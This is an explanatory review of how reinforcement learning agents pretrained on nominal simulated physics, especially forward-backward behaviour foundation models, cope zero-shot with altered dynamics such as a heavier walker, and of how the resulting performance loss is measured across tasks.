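# Zero-shot transfer to altered dynamics after pretraining on nominal physics

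## What does it mean for a pretrained agent to meet altered physics?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn it reward. Trial and error on real machines is slow and breaks things, so agents often learn in a simulator or from previously recorded data and are then used elsewhere. The physics never quite matches, because simulators get friction slightly wrong, motors wear, and robots pick up loads nobody modelled. Zero-shot transfer to altered dynamics means running such an agent, with its weights frozen, under physics that differs from the physics of its training. How much useful behaviour survives depends on the agent, the change in physics, and whether the training contained one version of the physics or several. This last factor is not always obvious from published results.

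One example is a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane and has a motor at each hip, knee and ankle. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, pretrained an agent on a million recorded steps of this walker at its normal weight. That single unperturbed setting is the nominal physics. They then made the torso, thighs, shins and feet up to 100 per cent heavier and, without giving the agent any data from the heavier body, had the same frozen networks control it in four tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping.

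### The walker as a decision process

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen's (2024) doctoral thesis, sets out the standard vocabulary in full, and it applies directly to the walker. The state *s* is a list of 24 numbers describing the body's pose and motion at one instant. The action *a* is six numbers, one command per motor. The transition function P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each possible next state *s′* after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. A reward function defines the task by scoring each step. For walking, it rewards an upright torso and forward speed. The policy π(*a* | *s*) is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

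The return adds up the rewards of an episode, meaning one run from start to finish. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agrawal and colleagues pretrain with γ = 0.98, at which a reward 50 steps further off keeps about 36 per cent of its weight. States, actions, transition function, reward and starting conditions together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything needed to predict what comes next.

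Doubling the walker's mass is a dynamics shift. The reward for walking and the policy stay the same, and the joints may pass through the same angles, but a given torque now moves the leg less. The effects accumulate because each slightly wrong step leads to a state the agent would not otherwise have reached, and the next action starts from there.

Researchers use a contextual Markov decision process to describe many possible bodies at once. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) combined earlier versions of the idea into one definition. A context *c* identifies one environment in a family and stays constant for the whole episode. For the walker, *c* could be the body mass, and P becomes P_c. An experiment needs a training set and a test set of contexts. The agent learns only from the training set, and its score is its expected return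 on the test set. Under this definition, the policy may use the history of the current episode to adjust its behavior, but it gets no practice episodes in the test contexts.

Usually the context is hidden. The 24 numbers in the walker's state don't include its mass, so a light body and a heavy one can have identical states and then move differently. An agent with memory could in principle work out the mass by comparing its recent commands with the motion that followed. Whether it learns to depends on its training.

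### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Jeen's thesis uses a smart thermostat to separate two problems that people call zero-shot. A thermostat trained to hold a house at 22°C has to generalise to a new task if it is then asked for 18°C. If it is instead moved to an office and still asked for 22°C, it has to generalise to new dynamics, because the office heats up and cools down differently.

Researchers working on behaviour foundation models (BFMs) usually mean the first. A BFM trains without rewards and returns a policy for a new task as soon as someone specifies it. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) define zero-shot transfer as producing optimal policies for any reward function with no further learning. Their definition doesn't mention changes in physics. The survey by Kirk and colleagues defines the term more broadly, as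 transfer across any difference between training and test contexts, so it covers the heavier walker.

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, write a task as a pair of parameters, one for the dynamics and one for the reward, which makes it easy to see which one an experiment changes. They also point out that "zero-shot RL" is an awkward name, because a BFM ordinarily needs a large set of reward-labelled states before it can start on a new task, while zero-shot generalisation usually requires a good first attempt with no prior data.

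The BFM experiments on altered physics change both the task and the physics. The agent receives its task only after pretraining and carries it out in physics that its training data did not contain. Isolating the effect of the physics requires holding the task and the agent fixed and comparing returns across contexts.

Studies also differ considerably in what the agent may see beforehand. Agrawal and colleagues supply four demonstrations of each task, recorded in nominal physics. An optimiser then searches for a task vector *z*, the input that specifies the task for the frozen networks. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) provide the reward and a short reward-free trajectory from the new physics. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) specify the task through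 reward-labelled examples, typically at most 10,000, and give the agent a memory of its last 32 steps.

| Study | Physics in pretraining | Physics at test | What the agent receives at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | One nominal setting | Changes to mass, gravity, friction, contact and motors | Four demonstrations per task from nominal physics |
| Bobrin and colleagues | Several, such as 16 wind settings for a simulated ant | Settings left out of training | The reward and a short reward-free trajectory from the new physics |
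| Jeen and colleagues | Two: mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times normal | 1.0 and 2.0 times normal | Reward-labelled examples and a running memory |
| Grigsby and colleagues, humanoid test | One agent without varied wind and gravity, others with | Wind and gravity inside and outside the training range | A motion to track; some versions also estimate the physics as they run |

These allowances are far from equivalent, because a trajectory from the new physics contains information about the heavier body and four nominal demonstrations do not. But collecting that trajectory requires running an exploratory policy on the altered machine, which on a real robot amounts to a calibration routine. *Learning When to Stop (2026)* uses a different setup for agents that imitate demonstrations under arbitrary dynamics shift. The learner gets unlabelled trajectories from the target environment and may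 abstain when it cannot act safely, so a high score can partly reflect abstaining at the right times.

### What can shift, and what counts as something else

Some shifts change the agent's body, for example by adding mass. Jeen and colleagues scale mass together with damping, a resistance in the joints that grows with speed. Agrawal and colleagues also add joint friction, a constant resistance of up to 30 newton-metres that each of the walker's motors must overcome to move its joint. For a simulated cheetah, they reduce the joints' range of motion to 60 per cent of normal.

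Contact with the ground can change too. In the same study, a four-legged robot runs on a floor that takes up to 0.25 seconds to build up its push against the feet, compared with the nominal 0.01 seconds. The effect resembles moving from pavement to mud or foam. The ground can also be more slippery. In this literature, "friction" can mean either the grip of a foot or the stiffness of a joint, which affect a gait very differently.

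Actuation covers everything between the agent's command and the resulting force. Agrawal and colleagues weaken the cheetah's motors by up to 30 per cent. For the four-legged robot, they leave the motors unchanged but clip the commands from a range of ±1.0 to ±0.3, so the robot never applies full torque even when the policy outputs a full-torque command. Delays are also changes to actuation. If commands take effect several steps late, the next state depends on an action the agent chose earlier, and the current state is no longer enough to predict it unless it includes the commands that have not yet taken effect.

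Finally, an outside force may push or pull on the robot. Wind is the usual example, and tilted gravity is another. Agrawal and colleagues add a sideways pull of up to 7.5 m/s² to the normal downward 9.81 m/s², which tilts gravity by up to 37.4 degrees, and the robot has to brace against it constantly.

Experimenters choose how far to change each parameter, and that choice affects what the results can show. Agrawal and colleagues stopped at 30 per cent weaker motors because at 40 per cent the cheetah could not sustain meaningful locomotion. Even when the cheetah can still move, any drop in return comes partly from the task getting harder and partly from the agent applying the wrong physics. Comparison with an oracle, an agent trained directly in the altered physics, would help to separate the two effects.

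Kirk and colleagues distinguish variation in dynamics from variation in observations, starting states and rewards. Moving the camera changes what the agent observes, but the same torque still swings the same leg through the same arc, so an agent that can recover the state from the new picture does not need a new way of moving. Shifting a cup ten centimetres along a table changes the starting state but not the physics. The agent may never have practised from that state, but what it learned about how its arm responds is still true.

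Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, show that an agent's predictions can get worse even when the rules of motion stay the same. They trained two agents with learned models of their environment in one room of a four-room maze, then measured the models' prediction error in the other rooms. Error rose when the observations contained global coordinates, especially far outside the training range, but stayed much steadier when they contained distances to nearby obstacles. The paper calls layout and location the "physical context", which can be confusing because mass and friction would fall under its "behavioural context".

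The formal definition does not fully separate altered physics from altered layout. Moving a wall also changes the transition function, because a step that used to succeed now ends in a bump. Bobrin and colleagues therefore count door positions as dynamics, along with wind and friction. Their maze results are evidence about hidden changes in general, but weaker evidence about physical changes such as a heavier leg.

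### Which agents, and where they keep the physics

This research uses four kinds of pretrained agent. The simplest is a policy trained for a single task. It has no separate model of the physics, and the nominal dynamics are implicit in the action it takes in each state. When a walker is made heavier, the policy keeps applying the torques that suited the lighter body, adjusted only by feedback from the state.

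BFMs learn to predict where the body will go under many different policies. Most of these studies build on the forward-backward (FB) method, in which two networks jointly encode how much time the agent is expected to spend in each future state. That prediction is specific to the transition function that produced the training data.

Other agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and plan with it. The planner typically simulates many action sequences in the model, adds up the predicted rewards for each, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again from the state it actually reaches. Replanning should absorb some error, but the model will still mispredict a heavier body at every step. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (Prasanna, Farid and colleagues, 2024) gives a world-model agent the context as an input. *Dynamics-Aligned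 Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) treats changes in gravity or friction as hidden, so the agent has to infer them. Both agents are trained on a distribution of contexts.

For robot policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, the nominal physics is whatever held on the robots that produced the recordings, which may not be a single setting. Bobrin and colleagues mention Open X-Embodiment, a large robotics dataset that pools data from 22 robot bodies. A policy trained on all of it has seen varied dynamics, even if nobody intended that.

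### One physics or several

If every walker in the training data has the same mass, the trajectories do not show how motion depends on mass. Training also does not favour an agent that estimates mass, whether or not the agent has a memory. Any other mass at test time is outside the training set, so the agent has to extrapolate, however small the change.

An agent trained at two settings of mass and damping already faces a different problem from one trained at a single setting. Jeen and colleagues trained at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal values, so testing at normal values requires interpolation, while testing at doubled values requires extrapolation. Domain randomisation goes further by drawing new physical parameters throughout training. In a humanoid test by Grigsby and colleagues with out-of-range wind and gravity, the agent trained without varied physics had a joint-position error of 194.7,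 compared with 151.6 for the basic agent trained with varied physics.

Training on one context and testing on many is a hard protocol. In 2021, Kirk and colleagues found that benchmarks using it focused on visual changes. Of the 55 test environments in their survey, 19 varied the dynamics, and only one varied the dynamics alone. In May 2026, Agrawal and colleagues said they believed theirs was the first BFM method to achieve robustness to changed dynamics from a single nominal dataset.

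The direct evidence is more recent and more limited than the number of papers on "unseen dynamics" suggests, and some of the cited work addresses a different question. Agrawal and colleagues cite the studies by Bobrin's and Jeen's groups as showing that standard BFMs fail when dynamics shift, but in both studies the standard FB agent had trained on a mixture of physics. Bobrin and colleagues illustrate the failure in a small grid world with movable doors. FB learned a consistent and correct route when trained on either of two layouts alone, but when trained on the pooled data, it blended the two and became unreliable even in layouts it had seen. This failure comes from mixing several physics without labels, which doesn't happen when an agent is pretrained only on the nominal walker.

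## How does a zero-shot agent store the physics it was trained on?

A forward-backward (FB) agent pretrained on the nominal walker stores mass, gravity and grip only through their effect on its predictions of where the body will spend its time. It stores no number for any of them. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the method, and the method's equations show fairly exactly where the physics is stored.

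### The successor measure

Take a fixed policy π. Its successor measure M_π(s, a, x) is the discounted time the agent will spend in state x if it starts in state s, takes action a and follows π from then on:

M_π(s, a, x) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = x), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

If the agent is certain to pass through x once, two steps from now, the entry for x is γ². The entries for all states add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 50 at the walker's discount factor of 0.98. Peter Dayan defined these entries for finite sets of states in 1993. In *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021), Blier, Tallec and Ollivier worked them out for continuous states, where x stands for a small region.

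No reward appears in the definition. To get the value of an action, multiply the time spent in each state by that state's reward and add up:

Q_π(s, a) = Σ M_π(s, a, x) r(x), summed over all states x

Q is the discounted return the agent can expect after taking action a. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes its two factors, M and r, as the evolution of the policy in the environment and the information about the task. For any given policy, switching the walker from walking to flipping changes only r, while doubling its mass changes only M.

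### Two networks instead of a table

With a handful of states, M would fit in a table. The walker's state is 24 continuous numbers, and every policy needs its own M, so FB approximates the table by a product of two vectors:

M_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x)

The vector z picks one policy π_z out of a large family, M_z is that policy's successor measure, and ρ(x) is how common state x is in the training data. F describes the future that follows from a state and an action, and B describes the ways of arriving at a state. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of these two vectors and adding the products. As Jeen reads the formula, the predicted time in x is high when the two vectors are similar.

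Touati and Ollivier give a small example that can be checked by hand. An agent on a circular track can step back, stay put or step forward, and vectors with two entries are enough for it to reach any place. B(x) is the point on a circle where place x lies, and F(s, a) is the point where the agent will be after taking action a in state s. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so it is highest for the action that brings the agent closest to the target. F contains the rule of motion ("forward adds one place"), while B only maps the places.

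For a real body, FB can store the physics only approximately. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exact vectors need at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs, which for a continuous body means infinitely many. With fewer, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily wrong. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) used 50 entries for the walker in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*. In Touati and Ollivier's maze, an agent with only 25 entries often stopped right next to its goal. So even before the dynamics change, FB holds a smoothed summary of the nominal physics that captures long-range structure better than local detail.

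### Training on recorded steps

FB learns from recorded steps (s, a, s′), using the fact that consecutive predictions have to agree. The discounted time in x is one step if the agent is there now, plus γ times the time predicted from the next state:

M_z(s, a, x) = [1 if x = s, otherwise 0] + γ E[M_z(s′, π_z(s′), x)]

Touati and Ollivier turn this into a loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Each update draws a recorded step, a random z and an unrelated state x from the data. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

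L = E[(F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z)·B(s)]

where a′ is the action π_z takes in s′, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks that the update treats as fixed. The squared term penalises disagreement between the prediction made at s and the one made at s′. Networks that output zero everywhere would make that term vanish, and the last term rules them out by favouring a high product for the state the agent occupies now. That term comes from expanding the square of the full error. It also means that training doesn't have to wait for the agent to hit one exact state, which in a continuous space practically never happens. (Later papers, including the one by Touati and colleagues, start counting at s′. This puts B(s′) in the last term and lowers every exponent of γ by one.)

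The transition function affects this loss only through the recorded s′ and through which states the data contain. For the nominal walker, every s′ came from a body of the same mass. Because the prediction at s′ was itself learned from later steps, the effect of that mass spreads backwards into the predictions for all earlier states and is not stored in a separate part of F.

### From a reward to a policy

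After pretraining, someone specifies a reward. Putting the product F·B into the formula for Q gives

Q(s, a) ≈ Σ F(s, a, z)·B(x) ρ(x) r(x) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, with z_r = E[r(x) B(x)]

The expectation is over the training data, so task inference averages B over recorded states, weighted by reward. For a single goal state g, this reduces to z_r = B(g), up to a scale that doesn't affect the agent's choices.

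FB defines π_z as the policy that takes, in every state s, the action a with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When z = z_r, this product is the value, for the reward r, of taking action a in state s and following π_z afterwards. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own values, which makes it optimal for r. Touati and Ollivier prove that, with exact F and B, this optimality holds for every bounded reward in the environment that F and B describe.

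The walker's motor commands are continuous, so the agent can't compare all of them. A third network, the actor, instead learns to output the action that maximises F·z. After pretraining, the actor issues the commands, so its outputs also reflect the nominal physics.

Touati and colleagues tested FB with unchanged physics on 13 tasks involving a maze, a walker, a cheetah and a four-legged robot. The agent received each task as 10,000 reward samples, or as the goal itself in the maze. FB averaged 81 per cent of the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained on the same data with the task's rewards included. Zheng and colleagues have since pointed out that F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F during training, and that it is unclear whether the two converge. Their simpler variant, which learns the successor measure of one fixed policy, scored 24 per cent higher than FB on average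 across ten domains, again on new tasks with unchanged physics.

Touati and Ollivier also bound how much performance is lost when the networks are imperfect. If F·B differs from the true M/ρ by at most ε, averaged over x, for every s and a, then the policy falls short of the best possible value by at most 3ε/(1 − γ), for rewards no larger than 1. The theorem doesn't require F and B to be trained in the environment where they are used, so it also covers networks trained on nominal physics that control a heavier body, with the shift counted as part of ε. But the bound is very loose. At γ = 0.98 it is 150ε, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no policy can fall short by more than 50. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is less than a third, while the quantity being approximated averages 50.

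### Two routes over the ice

In this invented example, an agent stands at a fork. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The short route crosses ice and reaches the goal in 2 steps with probability 0.95. Otherwise the agent slides into a ditch at the second step, which also ends the episode. The long route always reaches the goal in 5 steps.

Let each vector have one entry for the goal and one for the ditch, and ignore ρ. Then B(goal) = (1, 0) and B(ditch) = (0, 1), and perfect training gives

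F(fork, short) = (0.95 × 0.9², 0.05 × 0.9²) = (0.7695, 0.0405)

F(fork, long) = (0.9⁵, 0) = (0.590, 0)

The task is to reach the goal, so z = B(goal) = (1, 0). The short route across the ice scores 0.7695 and the alternative scores 0.590, so the agent correctly takes the short route.

Then the ice gets worse, and only half the crossings succeed. The short route is now worth 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405, less than the long one. But F still stores 0.7695 for the short route, so the frozen agent takes the ice on every attempt, however often it lands in the ditch.

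The agent's expected return has dropped by 0.3645. An oracle trained on the worse ice would have taken the long route and still lost 0.179, because the task itself is now harder. The remaining 0.1855 is due to the agent's outdated ranking.

A milder change would not have caused this loss. The short route remains better until its success rate falls below 0.729, where p × 0.9² equals 0.9⁵. At 0.8, the frozen agent values the ice at 0.7695 instead of the true 0.648, but it still chooses correctly. Only the ranking of the actions matters, so F can be quite wrong about the altered physics and do no harm until a slightly larger shift reverses the correct ranking and makes the agent's choice wrong.

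The same frozen F can also produce the safe choice. Touati and Ollivier express "reach this but avoid that" by subtracting the B vectors of forbidden states. If the ditch carries a penalty of 5, then z = (1, −5). The short route scores 0.7695 − 0.2025 = 0.567 and the long route still scores 0.590, so the agent takes the long route. The caution comes entirely from whoever set the penalty. Agrawal and colleagues use this freedom to choose z when they search for a task vector that works under many possible dynamics.

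### What may still hold

The goal is the same place on bad ice as on good ice, and B(goal) still identifies it. Some experimental evidence supports treating B as the more durable half. When Bobrin and colleagues gave their agent information about the current physics, they fed it only to F and shared B across all versions. Feeding it to B as well made performance worse. Touati and Ollivier also prove that training only F, with B fixed, produces policies that are optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of B's entries. An old B could therefore still work for those rewards on a heavier walker, if someone trained a new F for it.

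B depends on the physics too. It trains jointly with F on the same recorded steps, and Touati and Ollivier show that at the optimum it encodes each state by the states and actions that tend to lead there. If a heavy walker gets into a crouch through a different sequence of poses, retraining would change how B encodes that crouch.

How z is computed also matters. With the original training data and a known reward function, the average of r times B is the same for any body the agent will control. Collecting new reward labels on the altered body is riskier, because a heavier walker visits different states from those in the training data, and the plain average then gives a different z for the same task. Touati and Ollivier correct for this by rescaling for the difference between the two sets of states. Demonstrations also depend on the nominal physics, since the expert actions that Agrawal and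 colleagues try to reproduce suited the nominal body.

Feedback can also help the agent cope with altered dynamics, because the policy reads the current state at every step. If a heavy leg lags behind, the agent picks the action for the lagging pose. This helps as long as the training data covered such poses and the correction still pushes the right way. In another invented example on the circular track, a current carries the agent one extra place forward at every step. B needs no change, and adding the extra place to F would fix the problem completely. With the old F, an agent approaching the target from behind ends up one place past it. Each time it steps back, the current returns it, so it stays one place off permanently. Feedback doesn't help at the icy fork, because the fork looks the same on good ice and bad.

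### Where other agents keep it

HILP, another behaviour foundation model, stores physics as distances between states. *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) trains a map φ from states to vectors so that the distance between φ(s) and φ(g) equals the fewest steps needed to get from s to g. A policy then learns to travel as far as it can in any direction z on that map, with the reward (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z at each step. Extra mass changes the number of steps needed to get from one pose to another, so neither the map nor the policy matches the new dynamics. Park and colleagues explicitly assume that the dynamics remain the same at evaluation.

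A single-task policy stores much less than a zero-shot agent. At the fork, it stores only the choice to take the ice. Because it has no task vector, it can't be given a different one to produce a value for the long route.

A planning agent stores the 0.95, or something close to it, in its world model. If the model is frozen, the agent makes the same mistake as FB. Changing 0.95 to 0.5 in the model would fix this, because the agent would then pick the long route the next time it planned. In FB, the same number affects F for every state and every policy whose future crosses the ice, so a repair would have to change F for all of them. Touati and colleagues note that a world model learns one-step transitions that don't depend on any policy, while FB summarises the long-run future for a wide range of policies and never generates a trajectory. A world model's forecasts are also easy to check against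 the next observation.

Some recent BFMs store both one-step physics and long-run predictions. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) learns state features by predicting the features of the next few states from the current state and a sequence of actions. A regularization term keeps the features of different states from becoming too similar. The features explicitly encode one-step physics, but the agent still chooses actions using long-run predictions learned on top of them, and these become outdated when the dynamics change, as F does.

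### Why memory doesn't help by itself

A recurrent agent has a memory, so it can revise part of what it stores as it acts. Jeen and colleagues give F, B and the policy a separate memory each. The weights store whatever stayed constant throughout training, and the memory stores what varied from one episode to the next.

With one fixed mass and a fully observed state, a memory that estimates mass can't lower the training loss, because the history h adds nothing to the forecast of the next step:

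P(s′ | s, a, h) = P(s′ | s, a)

This equality no longer holds when the physics varies during training. If half the training episodes had good ice and half had bad, the best forecast for the short route without further evidence would be the average over both, 0.587. An agent that had slipped on a similar patch before the fork could lower its forecast towards 0.405, so training would now favour a memory that keeps track of slips.

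Grigsby and colleagues describe methods that adapt to new environments as sharing one idea, a training objective that can be minimised only by telling the environments apart. Their test bed is a grid of coloured cells whose layout is shuffled between environments, so almost no transition can be predicted without an estimate of the current layout. If every training grid had the same layout, a constant estimate would do equally well.

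In practice, sensors often omit part of the state, so an agent can need memory even when the physics never varies during training. A walker that observes only positions, for example, has to infer its speed. If it does so by comparing successive positions, the estimate stays accurate when the body's mass changes. But it may also learn to estimate speed from the torques it commands, and on a heavier body the same torques produce a different speed, so the estimate is wrong. Memory trained on one physics can then add an error that an agent with full observations would not have made.

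## How is the loss of performance measured across tasks?

In the icy fork example, simple arithmetic gave the best possible return on bad ice, so we could separate the loss caused by the harder task from the loss caused by the agent's outdated policy. The best possible return for a walker at twice its normal weight is unknown, so experimenters have to estimate these two losses from measured returns, and their choice of measure can change the conclusion.

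Experimenters usually freeze the agent, change one physical parameter in steps from its nominal value, run many episodes at each step and plot the mean return against the parameter. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with agents trained on fixed datasets. They scaled the simulated robots' body masses, kept all the networks fixed, and plotted the score against the scaling factor, with 1.0 as the nominal setting.

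Return varies between episodes. If episodes at one step have a standard deviation of 200 points, the mean of 10 episodes has a standard error of about 63, and the mean of 100 has one of 20. But extra episodes only make the estimate for one network more precise. Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce networks that perform quite differently with a heavy body, so a study needs several runs. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, trained with ten seeds per method and ran five episodes per seed in every version of the physics.

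### One altered setting, three percentages

Let J(c) be the agent's mean return in context c, and let c₀ be the nominal context. J_oracle(c) and J_random(c) are the returns of an oracle and of an agent that acts at random, both measured in the same altered physics. Three common measures are

Retention = J(c) / J(c₀)

Oracle ratio = J(c) / J_oracle(c)

Normalised return = (J(c) − J_random(c)) / (J_oracle(c) − J_random(c))

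A hypothetical walker earns a return of 900 at its normal weight and 450 when heavier. In the heavier body, an oracle earns 600 and a random agent earns 100. Retention is 450/900, or 50 per cent. The oracle ratio is 450/600, or 75 per cent. The normalised return is (450 − 100)/(600 − 100), or 70 per cent.

Even the oracle reaches only 600 on the harder task. If 900 was close to the best possible return at normal weight, about 300 of the 450 lost points come from the harder task and about 150 from the agent. In that case, the 50% retention overstates how much skill the agent lost.

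Retention also favours agents that performed poorly to begin with. An agent that drops from 300 to 270 retains 90 per cent, but one that earns 450 with the heavy walker is still the better choice for controlling it, even if it retains a smaller percentage.

Both simple ratios depend on where zero lies on the reward scale. If the designer adds 0.5 points per step to an episode of 1,000 steps, every return rises by 500 without any change in behaviour, yet retention rises to 68 per cent and the oracle ratio to 86. The normalised return stays at 70 because the bonus cancels out. With negative rewards, retention can rise when performance gets worse. In a standard task where a car must climb a hill, each step earns −1 point, so a car that needs 150 steps instead of 100 has a retention of 150 per cent.

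Normalised scores become noisy when the oracle barely beats random behaviour. If the oracle earns 120 and the random agent 100, a chance fluctuation of 10 points in the tested agent's return changes its normalised score by 50 percentage points.

Sometimes the altered physics changes the reward. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out that a slightly heavier torso changes a robot's energy consumption, which their simulator subtracts from the reward. The return could then fall even if the robot walked exactly as before. They instead counted how often the robot reached a goal that is the same for any body, such as walking 20 metres. However, a robot that falls after 19 metres then counts the same as one that falls at once.

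### From one setting to a range

A curve over many settings needs a summary. For a set C of contexts, the usual ones are

Worst case = the lowest J(c) over all c in C

Average = the mean of J(c) over all c in C

Area under the curve = ∫ J(c) dc over the tested range

Largest perturbation survived = the largest δ for which J(c) ≥ τ at every c within δ of c₀

The last one needs a pass mark τ, which the experimenter has to choose. Two invented agents show how much these summaries can disagree:

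| Body mass relative to normal | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of agent A | 900 | 850 | 700 | 450 | 150 |
| Return of agent B | 600 | 600 | 590 | 580 | 560 |

Agent A has the better average, 610 against 586, and the larger area, about 631 against 588. Agent B has a far better worst case, 560 against 150. With a pass mark of 450, A survives 75 per cent extra mass and B survives the whole range. With a pass mark of 650, A survives 50 per cent extra mass and B fails before anyone adds any. And if the experimenter had stopped at 1.5 times normal mass, A would have won on both average and worst case. (The area adds little here. Divided by the width of the range, it is an average in which the two end points count half.)

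The range also determines what an average measures. In RRLS, the walker's ground friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.7. About 85 per cent of that range lies above nominal, so a uniform average mostly measures how the walker performs with extra grip and is less useful for judging how it would perform on wet floors.

Zouitine and colleagues compared training methods on both summaries, varying three parameters at once for each of five simulated robots. They rescaled each score v as

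(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

TD3 trains only in nominal physics, so it scores 0 by definition. M2TD3 trains against an adversary that picks unfavourable physics, and it scores 1. RARL also trains against an adversary, but its adversary disturbs the robot with outside forces.

| Training method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, nominal physics only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
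| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |

M2TD3 has the best worst-case score, and domain randomisation has the best average. RARL beats the agent trained only on nominal physics in the worst case but scores lower on average, so whether it is more robust than nominal training depends on which measure is used. The spread is also large. For example, M2TD3's worst-case score on the humanoid standing task is 1.0 ± 3.32, which doesn't support much of a ranking.

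These scores are useful for comparing remedies, but they don't measure how much the nominal-only agent lost, because it scores zero whether it kept 95 per cent of its return or 5 per cent. Readers need the raw returns to work out the loss.

An agent can perform well on average but terribly in the worst case. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, with noisy actions, a baseline without robust training had a good average return but an extreme drop in the worst case.

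Worst cases are also hard to find. RRLS tests an even grid of settings, and a grid with ten values per parameter grows from 10 points for one parameter to 1,000 for three. Changing one parameter at a time takes fewer tests but misses combinations. A walker might manage a heavy torso and a slippery floor separately but fall when they occur together. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) replaces the grid with an optimiser that searches for the worst setting, and uses a grid on small problems to check that the optimiser finds it. Either search can miss the true worst case, which would make the published figure too optimistic.

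### Interpolation and extrapolation

Packer and colleagues varied how far the test physics lies from the training physics. Each of their six environments has three versions. D keeps the parameters at their default values. R samples each parameter from a range around its default every episode, and E samples each one from outside that range, either above or below. For the cheetah, motor power is 0.90 in D, between 0.70 and 1.10 in R, and either 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 in E.

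They trained on each version and tested on each, which gives nine success rates. DR, for example, means training on D and testing on R. They then condensed these into three numbers:

Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

Averaged over the six environments, PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 78 per cent on default, 71 on interpolation and 48 on extrapolation. On the one-legged hopper alone, it scored 86, 40 and 10. An algorithm with a respectable average can therefore fail almost completely on one body.

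Only DR and DE are direct evidence about agents pretrained on one physics. The interpolation score comes from agents trained on varied physics, and the extrapolation score combines DR and DE with RE, which also comes from agents trained on varied physics. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, so it drops sharply when any one part is low and is zero if any part is zero. For example, success rates of 60, 10 and 70 per cent have an ordinary mean of 47 but a geometric mean of 35.

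A failure in E also doesn't show which parameter caused it, because every parameter is extreme in every episode. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it also means that a low DE score isn't a natural estimate of how fragile nominal-only agents are.

### Many tasks, few training runs

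A behaviour foundation model performs many tasks, so its results need averaging over tasks as well as over physics and seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, set out the method that much of the field now follows. (They are a different group from Agrawal and colleagues, who ran the walker experiments.)

Their preferred average is the interquartile mean. It pools the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. A plain mean can depend heavily on a few unusual tasks, while a median doesn't change even if the agent scores zero on nearly half of all tasks. The interquartile mean also varies less than the median from one small set of runs to another.

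Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. They resample the existing runs with replacement, separately for each task, and recalculate the average. They repeat this many times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Using 100 training runs of each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games, they estimated that reliable comparisons of medians need roughly 50 to 100 runs, whereas published studies commonly use 3 to 10. With only three runs, even the bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

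The interquartile mean works well for comparing algorithms, but it can discard exactly the result a robot's owner most needs. Jeen and colleagues tested a standard FB agent, pretrained at two other settings of mass and damping, on a walker with both doubled:

| Task | FB agent | Oracle | Oracle ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 501 | 476 | 105% |
| Run | 218 | 301 | 72% |
| Stand | 475 | 715 | 66% |
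| Flip | 86 | 370 | 23% |

The mean of the four ratios is 67 per cent. Discarding the highest and lowest, as an interquartile mean would, gives 69 per cent. The summary looks slightly better because it leaves out the flip task, which the agent can hardly do at all. A real analysis pools individual runs instead of task averages, but with four equally represented tasks, if performance collapses on one, its runs can make up most of the discarded bottom quarter.

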